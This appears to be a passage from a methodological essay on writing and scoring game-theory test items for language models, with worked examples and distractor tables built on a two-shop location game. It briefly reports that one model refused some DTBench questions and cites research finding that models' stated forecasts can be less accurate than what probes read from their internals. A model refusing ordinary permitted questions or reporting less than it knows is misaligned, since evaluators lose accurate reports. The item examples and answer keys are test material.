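The percentage matters as well as the location. A solver who gives the rival a 25% chance of choosing North expects it in South, but should still open in South too, because South earns 3 on average and North earns 2.5. If the item recorded only the expected location, this solver would seem to have ignored its own forecast.

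Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, also compare stated beliefs with actions. In one of their games, each player asks for a number from 50 to 70, receives it, and gets a bonus for asking for slightly less than the other player. When told how many steps ahead the opponent reasoned, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave exactly the right number 49% of the time and was within one step on 99% of trials. Across the games, it nearly always worked out each individual best response correctly, but it reasoned for the wrong number of steps.

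In another condition, the four models had to infer the opponent's depth of reasoning from its past moves. At the deepest level, they predicted the opponent almost exactly but then, in 64 of 80 trials, asked for 70 when the best response was 50. The first failure was a wrong forecast, while this one was a wrong response to a good forecast. The actions alone wouldn't reveal that difference. The shop question reveals less about depth, because everyone who reasons two or more steps ahead opens in North.

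The third part shows how the solver reached its forecast. In a full answer, the solver explains that South is the rival's dominant strategy and that North is your best response to it. A matcher can check for those two points. Without the explanation, a correct forecast is weak evidence of how the solver reasoned, because a dominant action also has the highest average, maximum and minimum profit. A solver who assumes that the rival will aim for its highest possible profit, 4, also predicts South. Changing the numbers can't reveal this shortcut as long as the rival has a dominant action.

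It is less clear how often the explanation changes a grade. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate microeconomics problems, including some on competition between firms. Another model graded the final answers and the reasoning separately. When asked to explain their answers to the ordinary problems, the models got 62.2% of the final answers and 57.9% of the explanations right. But about 7% of the responses contained no explanation and automatically failed on reasoning, which could account for the whole gap.

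Asking for more than the action also changes the test. In Akimitsu's experiment, requesting an explanation raised accuracy by about six percentage points. The forecast question helps even more, since it prompts a solver who would have averaged the rows to think about the rival. Evaluators should therefore also ask for the action alone in separate runs and compare accuracy to measure how much the extra questions helped.

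The forecast and the explanation are still only what the model writes. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple classifiers to read information about the opponent from three models' internal numbers. In four of five tasks, the classifiers were more accurate than the models' own statements. A model that gives a poor forecast on the shop item may therefore hold better information about the rival than it reports.

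## Making questions harder by compressing information or leaving it ambiguous

Test writers can also make a question harder by changing only the stem. They can compress the information, describing the situation with fewer cues but still enough for the solver to work out everything the answer requires. They can also make the question ambiguous by leaving open something the answer depends on. Both tend to lower scores. A wrong answer to a compressed question is a mistake, but a solver who misses an ambiguous one may only have filled the gap differently from the test writer.

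The writer is badly placed to notice this, because someone who knows the missing fact tends to read it into the text.

### The two-shop question in four versions

In the original question, a table lists all eight profits. The second version puts the same profits into a story.

> You and a rival baker will each open a shop in either North or South. You choose at the same time, without talking. You both know everything written here, and each of you cares only about your own profit. If you both open in North, you earn 1 and the rival earns 2. If you open in North and the rival in South, you earn 3 and the rival earns 4. If you open in South and the rival in North, you earn 6 and the rival earns 1. If you both open in South, you earn 2 and the rival earns 3. Where should you open?

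All the information is still there, but the solver has to rebuild the table or keep track of what each of the eight numbers means without it. The third version keeps the opening and the final question but replaces the profits with three sentences.

> With a district to yourself, you would earn 3 in North or 6 in South. If the rival opens in the same district, you earn a third as much. The rival's only oven is in South, and taking its bread to North would cost more than the bread sells for.

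The solver can recover your four profits exactly. Without the rival next door, you earn 3 in North and 6 in South, and with it you earn 1 and 2. The question doesn't give enough information to recover the rival's four profits, but the solver only needs to know where the rival will open. The rival would lose money in North. Since it is about to open a shop, it must expect to make money somewhere, so it will open in South. You then earn 3 in North and 2 in South, so North is still the correct answer.

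The fourth version omits the sentence about the oven. The question still reads well, but it no longer contains any information about the rival's profits. As calculated earlier, North is right only if the chance that the rival opens there is below 1/6, which means the chance that it opens in South must be above 5/6, or about 83%.

| Chance that the rival opens in South | Your average profit in North | Your average profit in South |
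|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 80% | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 90% | 2.8 | 2.4 |

If the answer key still has North, a solver gets the point only by sharing a belief that appears nowhere in the question.

Many solvers would probably fill the gap with the most natural assumption, that the rival's profits mirror their own, but this doesn't lead to a single answer either. Each shop then wants to be where the other isn't, and both would rather be the one in South. The game has one Nash equilibrium with you in North and the rival in South, and another with the locations swapped. It also has a third in mixed strategies, where each shop picks its location at random with set probabilities. In that equilibrium, each shop opens in South with probability 5/6, the probability at which your two locations are worth the same to you.

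Whether a cue is strong enough depends on the profits as well as the wording. The oven makes it nearly certain that the rival will open in South. If the only cue were that the rival lives in South, a sensible solver might put the chance at 70%, and South would be the right answer. If the prize were 60, as it was earlier, instead of 6, even the oven might not be a strong enough cue.

### Missing facts, double meanings and hidden cards

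Some researchers use "ambiguity" more narrowly. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025), which tests whether models can tell what information they lack, separates semantic ambiguity from underspecification. A semantically ambiguous problem has several readings, each with its own answer, while an underspecified problem has a clear meaning but lacks a fact needed to solve it, like the two-shop question without the oven.

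The two-shop question can also be ambiguous. Suppose it asked where you should open "to come out ahead", and didn't mention that you care only about your own profit. The answer is North if coming out ahead means earning as much as you can, but South if it means earning more than the rival. Opening in North always leaves you 1 behind the rival, while South leaves you either 5 ahead or 1 behind.

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that ambiguity in this narrow sense is easier to spot than a missing fact, because the competing readings are in the request. Rereading the question may not be enough to find a missing fact, since nothing in the wording indicates it.

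Both faults differ from uncertainty within the game. In poker, you don't know the other player's cards, but you do know the deck, so you can work out the chances. The game theorist John Harsanyi treated unknown motives similarly, modeling each player as one of several types whose probabilities are known. *LLM Strategic Reasoning* (2025) includes games of this kind, in which a player doesn't know which of two payoff tables applies and must reason from probabilities.

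Suppose that in the two-shop question the rival will open next to its oven, which is in South with probability 90% and in North with probability 10%. You don't know where the rival will open, but North is the right answer, with an average profit of 2.8 against 2.4. If the probability of South were 80%, South would be right. If the oven were described only as "probably" in South, you couldn't determine the right answer, because "probably" could mean 60% or 95%, and the right answer changes between those two values.

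### What else a harder stem tests

Compression makes a question harder mainly by adding steps before the strategic ones. In the third version, the solver has to work out your profits, see that the rival would lose money in North, and conclude that it will open in South. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all three right only 73% of the time. Its score falls even if it never makes a mistake about best responses.

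The added steps partly test reading and background knowledge. The oven sentence is easy for anyone who knows how a bakery works. A similar clue about bond yields or air-defence radar would favour solvers who know finance or the military, even though the game would be no harder. That knowledge belongs in the test if the aim is to measure how well an investor or an officer reads a situation. Otherwise the score mixes strategic reasoning with knowledge of the subject.

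A test writer can find out whether a model missed a clue or failed to act on it by asking about the inference directly. *SimpleToM* (2024) does this with short stories in which the reader must infer whether a person is aware of some key information. Separate questions ask whether the person is aware of it, what the person will do, and whether that behaviour is reasonable. The study reports a gap between inferring a mental state and using it, so a model may answer the first question correctly and still fail to apply the answer. In the third version of the shop question, the test writer could ask where the rival will open. But like the forecast question in the free-answer version, this would also prompt the solver to think about the rival.

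With an ambiguous question, the solver has to guess what the test writer had in mind. A model familiar with exams may notice that the fourth version looks like a trick question and that South is the obvious choice, and pick North for that reason. Its answer would be marked correct even though it had reasoned strategically, in a sense, about the test writer and formed no view about the rival.

Broad options compress the possible actions and can cause the same problem. Suppose the options were "Keep away from the rival" and "Go for the bigger market", and the test writer marked the first as correct, meaning that the solver should open in North. A solver who wrongly expects the rival in North would want to open in South, the bigger market. Both options fit that plan, so the solver could choose the option marked correct while intending to open in the wrong place. Using place names as the options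 avoids this, but options about foreign policy or business strategy are often this broad.

### Tables compared with stories

*TMGBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gave models the same 144 two-player games that Ferraz and colleagues used, first as tables and then as stories. GPT-4o wrote five stories for each game, about subjects such as business, law and transport. The models had to list every Nash equilibrium in which neither player randomises. The correct answer is one pair of actions in 108 of the games, two pairs in 18 and none in the other 18.

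When they reasoned step by step about the tables, o3-mini got 93% of the games entirely right, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each got 80%. All three did worse on the stories. For games without an equilibrium, Claude's accuracy on the stories was less than a quarter of its accuracy on the tables.

Most of these stories are 250 to 400 words long, far longer than a table, so they don't compress the game. The published sample also gives every payoff as a number in brackets. The models therefore had to find the game in a longer text, as in the second version of the shop question, but didn't have to infer any missing payoffs.

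The published sample suggests that the drop may also come from errors in the stories that human reviewers missed. Sarah owns a small coffee shop and can keep her prices or lower them, while Mark, who runs a large chain, can stay away or expand into her area. In the story, if Sarah keeps her prices, she struggles when the chain stays away but does fairly well when it moves in next door. That makes little sense as business, and a list of her preferences in the same file ranks those two outcomes in the opposite order. Sarah should lower her prices whatever Mark does if the story's numbers are right, but she should keep them if the list is right, because Mark does better by staying away.

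One sample can't show how common such contradictions are. But a model that relied on what it had learned about coffee shops instead of the numbers in brackets would lose points here, and its error would look like weak strategic reasoning. The models are also from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

Presenting a game as a story instead of a bare table can make it harder, but a well-known story or name may also make it easier by letting a model recall the solution instead of computing it. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, tested a model that recognised familiar games. When given anonymous tables of numbers for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, it solved 34% of those with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five.

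*GT-HarmBench* comes closest to a controlled test of compression in strategic questions. Its stories about AI risks describe payoffs in phrases such as "by far my worst case", without numbers. The researchers tested 14 models on these stories and on versions that also gave the numbers, using the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, a game in which each side wants the other to back down and both suffer badly if neither does. Adding the numbers raised the share of equilibrium answers by 7.7 percentage points and lowered the share of answers with the highest total payoff by 10.6 points. In 490 prisoner's dilemmas with no story, the models chose the equilibrium action 91% of the time on average. With the stories alone, both sides cooperated in 47% of cases.

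Some models may have misread the payoffs, but others may have understood them and still declined to start an arms race, so the results don't show that the stories were simply harder. The average also hides large differences between models. The numbers made the GPT-5 models much less cooperative, hardly affected Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and made Grok 4.1 Fast more cooperative.

The same project gives some idea of how much a short description leaves open. GPT-5.1 classified 604 of the 1,612 entries in a catalogue of AI risks as involving several parties with interacting choices. It matched each of those 604 to an average of three of the six standard games, though its instructions encouraged generous matching. The finished stories were much clearer. Two people read 30 of them without seeing the payoffs and had to say which of the six games each one was. They agreed on 26. On the other four, at least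 one reader chose a different game from the intended one.

A story can also change a model's answers when the prompt states the payoffs. In an experiment by Lorè and Heydari, GPT-4 played the prisoner's dilemma as a meeting between chief executives or as a conversation between friends hoping to compromise. Using the experiment's published charts, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues report in *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) that GPT-4 cooperated in none of 300 runs with the business story and in about 296 of 300 with the friends story. As *Framing the Game* (2025) notes, the prompts also contained the payoff table, so the model didn't have to infer the payoffs from the story.

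Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues call two stories payoff-equivalent if they have the same actions and payoffs under different names. By that definition, changing the story shouldn't change the answer. But friends who hope to compromise want something that the payoffs may not include, and a solver could reasonably conclude from the story that the table is incomplete. To make a question harder without changing the underlying game, a test writer needs a story that gives the players no new reasons to act. The shop question is meant to do this by stating that each shop cares only about its own profit.

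### When more complicated inputs were easier

*A2RBench* (Ma, Ma et al., 2026) studied ambiguity in abstract puzzles. Each puzzle shows several inputs with their outputs, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new input. The researchers created up to nine variations of each puzzle and measured the complexity of the inputs. Accuracy was highest on the variation with the highest measured complexity, at 54.8%, nearly three times the accuracy on the original puzzles. They concluded that highly structured inputs leave fewer possible rules, and that difficulty comes from ambiguity about the rule rather than from complicated inputs.

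The measure of complexity makes this hard to accept as it stands. It is the size of each input after compression with gzip, a standard program for shrinking files, divided by the original size. Since gzip adds about 20 bytes, very short inputs get bigger, which gives them a high ratio. The easiest variation had an average ratio of 4.3, about what an input of six characters would give. It also belongs to a group meant to cover edge cases, such as empty or single-element inputs. The inputs that scored as most complex were therefore probably the shortest.

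Short inputs could also be easy because different rules can give the same output for them. One published puzzle has a rule that swaps cells within blocks of four, and its examples include an empty grid and a grid with one cell, both of which stay the same. If the new input also had only one cell, a solver could copy it without knowing whether the rule swapped cells within blocks or reversed every row, since both would leave it unchanged.

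The same distinction applies to strategic questions. The third version of the shop question doesn't give the rival's exact profits, but it still has one right answer because the rival would choose South under every plausible set of profits. Among strategic questions, the evidence from A2RBench applies only to those where a solver has to infer a rival's habits from past moves. If the rival's last three shops were all in the southern half of their towns, it may prefer the south, or it may choose wherever the market is bigger or competitors are few. More examples help only if these explanations predict different moves in them.

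A formal check on a puzzle doesn't remove this kind of ambiguity. Ma and colleagues ran each rule forwards and then backwards to confirm that this returned the original input. The check shows that the rule is reversible and gives one output for each input, but it can't show that the examples are enough to identify the rule. They relied on a model to judge that.

### Asking which fact is missing

*QuestBench*, by Li, Kim and Wang, tests whether a model can identify what information an underspecified problem is missing. They took problems with one answer, removed a single fact from each, and had the model choose from a list what to ask. In one simple example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the task is to find how many she has left. The right question is how many she had at first. One way to find it is to start from the quantity to be solved for and trace back what it depends on until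 you reach a value that isn't given.

Leading models of early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose the right question to ask over 80% of the time in school mathematics but less than half the time in logic and planning. They often failed to choose the right question even when they could solve the complete version of the problem. In planning problems, they also rarely chose "not sure" when that was an option.

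The fourth version of the shop question could become a sound item in the same way, by keeping the stem and asking which fact would settle where to open. The options could be the rival's profits in each district, the rent on your current shop, and the shops' opening date. The first is right because your best location depends on the rival's choice, which depends on its profits. This version has a defensible key and tests whether the solver looks at the game from the rival's side.

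If the only options are North and South, a model has to pick one even if it would otherwise have objected that the question lacks essential information, so the test would hide its ability to notice this. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that models may recognise that essential information is missing and still give a definite answer.

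Real requests often leave out details, which is one argument for testing models on incomplete questions. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which people passed on instructions through a chat window and included every detail only 34% of the time. In another experiment it cites, AI agents fixed more software problems when follow-up exchanges supplied the missing details. Neither experiment involved competition. Researchers seem to have run few controlled experiments that shorten a strategic scenario, or hide part of it, while keeping the correct answer the same, so the effect of compression on strategy scores is still largely unknown.

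### How often people agree with the key

If a question is ambiguous, people's answers should show it. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) took 30 questions from each of nine tests and had 117 people each answer some of them. People rated options on a slider from 0 to 100, then reported their confidence on a second slider. The researchers counted an answer as agreeing with the key if the keyed option got the highest rating or, on questions with a single rating slider, if the rating fell on the key's side of the scale.

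| Test | Options per question | Answers that agreed with the key |
|---|---|---|
| Simple ethical questions | 2 or 3 | 88% |
| BigToM (beliefs and actions) | 2 | 82% |
| Irony | 2 | 73% |
| Fantasy reasoning | 2 | 73% |
| Dark humour | 2 | 73% |
| Moral permissibility | 2 | 72% |
| Social IQA (everyday situations) | 3 | 68% |
| Ambiguous stories | 4 | 53% |
| Social support | 3 | 45% |

The average was 69.7%. Ying and colleagues put chance at 50% and describe the result for social support as below it, but they divided that slider into three ranges, so a random rating would match the key about a third of the time. The agreement is still poor. In one item, the key for the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is "unsupportive", but people gave it an average of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness.

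Some of the disagreement comes from overlapping options. In one question, Jan searches the house because she is scared that a robber could be there, and the solver has to say why. The answer marked correct is that she was afraid of criminals, and the other options are "be safe" and "secure". Most people rated all three as highly likely. A multiple-choice format would have hidden this overlap by forcing them to choose one.

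The findings show that a published key can differ from what most readers would answer, and that test developers may not know this unless they ask readers. They don't suggest that 30% of the keys in strategic tests are wrong, because none of the nine tests is about games with payoffs, and several are about taste or morals, where people can disagree even when a question is worded well. BigToM, whose questions are about what characters believe and will do, is the closest to strategy and has the second-highest agreement.

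The confidence ratings help explain a split in the answers. On some questions about irony and fantasy, people confidently chose opposite ends of the scale, which suggests that they read the text in two different ways. On others, people confidently chose the middle, so they had a definite view that neither option expressed. A simple vote count would not distinguish these cases.

### Telling a hard question from a faulty one

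A low score can't show whether a question is hard or faulty. The most direct check is to have several experts solve it independently, without the key, and write down what they assumed. Experts also checked questions for DTBench, the decision theory test mentioned earlier. If a question has a numerical threshold, as the shop question does, the experts can estimate the probability too. If five experts put the chance that the rival opens in South at 90% or more after reading the oven sentence, the text settles the answer well enough. If their estimates without that sentence range from 50% to 90%, some fall below the 83% threshold and others above it, so the question needs repair even if most of the experts choose North.

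Experts can share an assumption, especially if they all learned game theory from similar textbooks. If a panel is unanimous but can't point to the sentence in the question that supports its estimate, the test writer should worry.

Disagreement among ordinary people is less conclusive, because they also disagree on sound questions that many of them get wrong. One way to distinguish sound questions from flawed ones is to show people the argument for the keyed answer and ask again. Someone who averaged the rows in the original table should accept the argument about the rival's profits, but someone who chose South in the fourth version can fairly reply that the text gives no reason to be more than 83% certain of the rival's choice.

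Test developers can also check whether stronger solvers do better on a question. They usually measure this with item discrimination, the correlation across test-takers between their score on that question and their total on all the others. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calculates it for MMLU and reports 0.84 for one question and values near or below zero for two others. On those two, some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse. A wrong answer key can cause this, because solvers who know the subject avoid the answer marked correct.

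*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a related check on pairs of questions. If all questions measure the same ability, test-takers who get one right should be more likely to get another right, so a question that correlates negatively with others deserves a closer look. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) lists wrong answer keys and reliance on skills outside the test's purpose among the causes of bad questions. Because the check assumes that all questions measure the same ability, it can also flag a question for being the only one about strategy in a test of something else.

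The two-shop question shows how these statistics can mislead. A solver who averages the rows reasons better than one who guesses, but does worse on this question. If all the test-takers are of these two kinds, the question has negative discrimination even though it is sound. Discrimination turns positive only when enough test-takers work out what the rival will do.

Small samples are also a problem. With twelve models, a correlation must be above about 0.58 or below about −0.58 for luck to be an unlikely explanation. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* found its estimates fairly stable with 122 models and 1,000 questions, far more than a new strategic test is likely to have. Such statistics can help decide which questions experts should read first, but they can't show what is wrong with a question.

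Ying and colleagues recommend systematically withholding and supplying information because restoring the missing fact is the most informative experiment. A test developer could give the same models all four versions of the shop question. If a model fails with the table, the strategic step is too hard for it. If it succeeds with the table but fails with the full story, it has trouble extracting the numbers. If it fails only in the third version, it probably missed what the oven implies. An answer marked wrong in the fourth version is not a failure, because the text doesn't support any one answer as correct.

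Accuracy can recover even if the shorter question was sound, because spelling out an inference makes any question easier. For example, replacing the oven sentence with "The rival will open in South" would help many solvers, even though the oven sentence already implied it. So the developer still needs experts to confirm that the shorter text contains enough information to determine the answer.

Reversing the fact is a useful last check, and it produces a contrast set like the one described earlier. If the oven is in North, and taking bread to South would cost more than the bread sells for, the correct answer becomes South, and a solver who understood the clue will switch. If even the experts don't switch, the sentence doesn't convey what its writer thinks it does.

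## Strategic questions that have a correct answer

A strategic question has a correct answer only if its writer has settled what the solver may assume about the other players. The answer to the two-shop question depends on a solution concept, which is a rule for predicting what players will do from their available actions and payoffs. Here, the rule is that nobody picks an action if another would be better for them whatever the others do. North is correct if the question gives all the relevant profits and the rival follows that rule.

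### Where the key comes from

Some answers are correct only if you can trust the other player's reasoning much more. The economists Miguel Costa-Gomes and Vincent Crawford designed a guessing game for experiments with people, and *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2025) later used it to test models. In one version, you may guess any number from 100 to 900, and your target is half of the other player's guess. The other player may guess any number from 100 to 500, and their target is one and a half times your guess. You both know these rules and guess at the same time, and each of you earns more the closer your guess is to your own target. What should you guess?

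The other player can't go above 500, so your target is at most 250 and any higher guess is a mistake. If the other player knows you won't go above 250, they won't go above 375. Half of 375 is 187.5, so you shouldn't go above that either. After nine of these cuts, alternating between the two players, your highest sensible guess is down to 100, the lowest guess you're allowed. The correct answer is therefore 100, and the other player should guess 150. But each cut after the first assumes something more: that the other player is rational, that they know you are, that they know you know they are, and so on.

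Actual opponents may not reason that far. In the beauty contest game, which Kader and Lee also used, eleven players each choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. In the only Nash equilibrium, everyone chooses 0, but few people do that in experiments. Suppose the other ten all choose 33, roughly two thirds of the 50 that random players would average. If you choose 0, the target is 20 and you lose, because you are 20 away from it and they are only 13 away. You would have won with 21, but a test with 0 as its key would mark 21 wrong. The stem therefore has to state that everyone is rational and knows that everyone else is, or ask for the equilibrium by name.

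A test writer can avoid assuming that the rival is rational by stating how likely the rival is to open in each location, as in the earlier version with a 90% chance of South. The solver can then calculate the answer, but no longer has to work out what the rival will do, which was the strategic part. That answer is also correct only if the shopkeeper wants the highest average profit, and a cautious shopkeeper might prefer South because its worst case is better. The question "Which location earns more on average?" has a correct answer whether or not the shopkeeper is cautious.

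STEER, the 2024 test by Raman and colleagues, takes its correct answers from economic theory. It splits rationality into small elements and tests them separately. Some elements, such as preferring more utility to less, have a clear answer in theory. But in games, the best choice depends on beliefs about the other players, and when several people's preferences have to be combined, impossibility results can rule out every desirable answer. Raman and colleagues also point out that people often depart from the prescribed choice even where the theory is clear. A poll of ordinary people would therefore be a poor source of correct answers.

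Experts can supply an answer key where theory and arithmetic don't. LMCA, a companion to the decision theory test DTBench, has models rate 1,461 arguments against positions in decision theory, philosophy and AI risk. Epoch AI explains that conclusions in these fields are often contested, but people can still judge the quality of a single argument. A model's score is the correlation between its ratings and the experts'. Researcher Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments, and other experts gave some a second rating. Based on how much the raters disagreed, Cooper and colleagues estimate that a model with ideal judgement would score about 85 out of 100. A model that scored well above that would probably be copying the raters' quirks.

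Researchers can also find errors without knowing the right answer. ACCoRD, from the same team, might ask one instance of a model for the probability of A and another instance for the probability of A and B together. The second number can't be higher than the first. If the model gives a 60% chance that the rival opens in South, and a 70% chance that the rival opens in South and cuts its prices, the two answers contradict each other whatever the rival does. This check requires no assumptions about the rival, but a model can be perfectly consistent and still predict the rival badly.

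### DTBench and the 98% score

DTBench has 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, in which your decision is evidence about what others have done or will do. The other party may be a copy of you or someone who has accurately predicted your choice. The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote the vast majority of the questions. According to Epoch AI, 407 have objectively correct answers, and the other 130 ask about attitudes.

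The name comes from Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if they expected you to take only that box, and nothing if they expected you to take both. Philosophers disagree about which choice is right, so the question has no agreed correct answer.

A question about the same problem can still have a correct answer if it names the theory to apply. Suppose the predictor is right 50.02% of the time, whichever choice you make, and the question asks what evidential decision theory recommends. This theory treats your choice as evidence about what the predictor did. Taking one box is then worth $500,200 on average, and taking both is worth $499,800 plus $1,000, or $500,800. The correct answer is to take both, and even someone who rejects the theory can agree that this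 is what it recommends. A solver who only remembers that the theory is famous for recommending one box will get the question wrong, because it recommends one box only when the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

Claude Fable 5 scored 98% in results published in August 2026, far above the 40% expected from guessing. That score corresponds to between seven and ten errors on the 407 questions with an answer key. When Cooper and colleagues calculated Fable 5's score on their overall index, they used Claude Opus 5's answers to any questions Fable 5 refused, so a few of the correct answers may be Opus 5's.

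Emery Cooper independently checked every question, and the team expects a perfect solver to score 100% or extremely close to it. A second expert should catch most errors, though two colleagues may share a mistaken assumption. Even rare errors in the answer key matter when a model scores close to 100%. If the key were wrong on four questions, or 1% of the test, those questions could account for about half of Fable 5's errors.

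One percentage point is also only about four questions, so DTBench is no longer much use for ranking the best models. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) found that once a model family does well on a benchmark, developers tend to use it less for later models or drop it altogether. Cooper and colleagues plan to retire saturated tests from their index.

The 98% score is good evidence that the model can apply stated principles to short cases that contain everything it needs. Most of the questions are original, so the model is less likely to have recalled the answers than it would be with famous games. The score is much weaker evidence that the model would recognise such a case by itself. For example, an AI agent negotiating with another company's agent might first have to discover that both run on the same model, a fact that a test question about copies has to state.

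Applying a theory correctly also doesn't make a model a good judge of arguments. The overall index gives DTBench a weight of 20%, ACCoRD 20% and LMCA 60%. Opus 5 had the highest index score, 73.6. If it scored between 90 and 100 on DTBench, its average on the other two tests would be between 67 and 70, while the estimated ceilings on those tests average about 89.

### Estimating how far ahead a model reasons

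An accuracy score doesn't distinguish between wrong answers. Behavioural economists instead estimate how many steps of reasoning would produce a player's choices. In the level-k model, which the first section used for the two shops, each player expects everyone else to reason exactly one step less. In the cognitive hierarchy model, each player expects the others to be a mixture of all the lower levels. The proportions come from a Poisson distribution, whose single parameter $\tau$ is the average number of steps.

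The two models can give different predictions even for the two shops. Kader and Lee give an example with $\tau = 1.5$, where a two-step player expects 40% of the others to choose at random and 60% to reason one step ahead. The random players would open in North half the time and the one-step players would open in South, so the chance of a rival in North is 20%. This is above the threshold of 1/6, so the two-step player opens in South. A three-step player puts the chance at about 14% and opens in North. In the level-k model, a two-step player already opens in North.

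Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, added noise to the cognitive hierarchy model and fitted it to the choices of 22 language models. Each model played 13 one-shot games 30 times. The predicted share of runs in which it chooses action $j$ is

$$p_j = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \frac{\tau^k e^{-\tau}}{k!}\cdot\frac{e^{\gamma k U_j^{(k)}}}{\sum_a e^{\gamma k U_a^{(k)}}}$$

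The first fraction is the share of players who reason $k$ steps ahead. In the second, $U_j^{(k)}$ is the payoff such a player expects from action $j$, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly players respond to differences in payoff. A player with $k = 0$ chooses every action equally often. The researchers counted the model's choices and searched for the values of $\tau$ and $\gamma$ that made those counts most likely.

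One game with two actions can't determine both values, because it yields only one number. Suppose a model opens in North in 80% of runs. In level-k terms, it could be reasoning two steps ahead in 80% of runs and one step in the rest. It could also be reasoning two steps ahead in 60% of runs and picking at random in the other 40%, which gives the same total because half of the random picks would be North. An evaluator could tell these apart by putting the model in the rival's position, where one step is enough to find South. The model would choose South every time in the first case, but only 80% of the time in the second.

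Jia and colleagues fitted each game separately, so their estimates for games with two actions need particular caution. OpenAI's o1 had a depth of 4.741 in the basic competitive game but 0.143 in the basic mixed-motive game, a type that includes the prisoner's dilemma. Taken literally, 0.143 means that o1 chose at random in 87% of runs, which is hard to believe of a model that came first in four games. In a prisoner's dilemma, every player who reasons at least one step ahead betrays the other, so the formula cannot represent a player who understands the game and prefers to cooperate, and it would give a depth of zero to a model that cooperated all 30 times.

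High estimates can mislead too. In that mixed-motive game, the model with the highest estimated depth, 3.895, was Granite 3.1 MoE, which has three billion parameters. Where betrayal is the dominant strategy, a model that always betrays looks the same whether it reasons one step ahead, reasons ten steps ahead, or has a habit of choosing that option. In one game with incomplete information, six models received exactly the same estimate, 4.225. This is probably the value the fitting procedure returns when a model makes the predicted choice every time.

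Step-by-step prompting had no consistent effect. It raised Claude 3 Opus from 1.131 to 4.264 in the basic competitive game and lowered it from 3.390 to 0.270 in the basic cooperation game. *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, the version published at the NeurIPS conference, also examined the models' written reasoning. Some models formed a belief about the opponent, while others used maximin, choosing the action with the best worst case. Longer reasoning didn't consistently lead to better decisions.

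Kader and Lee collected 100 answers per model in each version of the beauty contest. They first confirmed that every model understood the rules and could find the best number when told what the others had chosen, so a shallow answer in the game itself suggests that the model forecast the others' choices poorly. These are some of the estimated depths when the target was two thirds, half or four thirds of the average.

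| | Two thirds | Half | Four thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4** | 2.39 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| **o1** | 4.42 | 2.52 | 0.95 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 2.87 | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| **Claude 4 Sonnet, thinking** | 4.00 | 2.83 | 0.00 |
| **People** | 0.00 | 1.08 | 0.36 |

With a target of four thirds, the equilibrium is for everyone to choose 100, and reaching it takes only three steps, from 50 to 67, then to 89, then to 100. The models did far worse on this version, although it should have been easier. Kader and Lee suggest that the training texts mostly discuss versions in which the numbers go down. If so, much of the depth in the first column comes from familiarity with a famous game. The human figures are also rough, since the 95% interval for the 0.00 reaches 1.09.

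The ranking changed again in the money request game, an earlier game similar to the one Zhang and Sarkar used. Each player requests an amount from 11 to 20 and gets a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the other player. Asking for 20 counts as no strategic reasoning, 19 as one step, 18 as two, and so on. People mostly reasoned two or three steps ahead and did better than every model except Google's Gemini Flash Thinking. Many of o1's answers showed no strategic reasoning or looked random.

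Even here, a player's request doesn't always show how many steps ahead they reasoned. Kader and Lee classed requests of 15 or less as random, partly because few people go that low, so a player who reasoned five steps ahead would count as guessing. More steps aren't necessarily better either, since the best request against someone who asks for 19 is 18, and a player who goes on to 17 loses the bonus. No single number is an equilibrium, so a multiple-choice version would have a correct answer only if the question described the opponent. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the methods are now more interesting than the rankings.

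### Wrong answers that identify a mistake

An evaluator can apply the same idea to a test with an answer key by choosing wrong answers that each result from a particular mistake. The guessing game at the start of this section suits this well because the first few levels of reasoning lead to different guesses.

| Your guess | Steps of reasoning that lead to it |
|---|---|
| 500 | none (the middle of your range) |
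| 150 | one |
| 250 | two |
| 112.5 | three |
| 187.5 | four |
| 100 (key) | five, seven, or any number from nine up |

A solver who picks 250 probably stopped reasoning after working out that the other player will guess 500. Giving partial credit for closeness to the key, 100, would be a mistake, because the one-step answer of 150 is closer to it than the two-step answer is. The key is the least informative option about how many steps a solver took, because five steps and seven steps both lead to it, while six lead to about 141.

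In the original two-shop question, four different mistakes lead to the only distractor: averaging the rows, avoiding the worst case, aiming for the 6, and expecting the rival to open in North. Adding two more locations for you helps to separate them. In the table below, the rival can still open only in North or South, and it earns more in South wherever you open.

| You open in | Your profit if the rival is in North | Your profit if the rival is in South | What leads to this choice |
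|---|---|---|---|
| **North** (key) | 1 | 3 | expecting the rival in South |
| **South** | 6 | 2 | averaging the rows |
| **East** | 2.5 | 2.5 | avoiding the worst case |
| **West** | 7 | 0 | chasing the highest profit, or expecting the rival in North |

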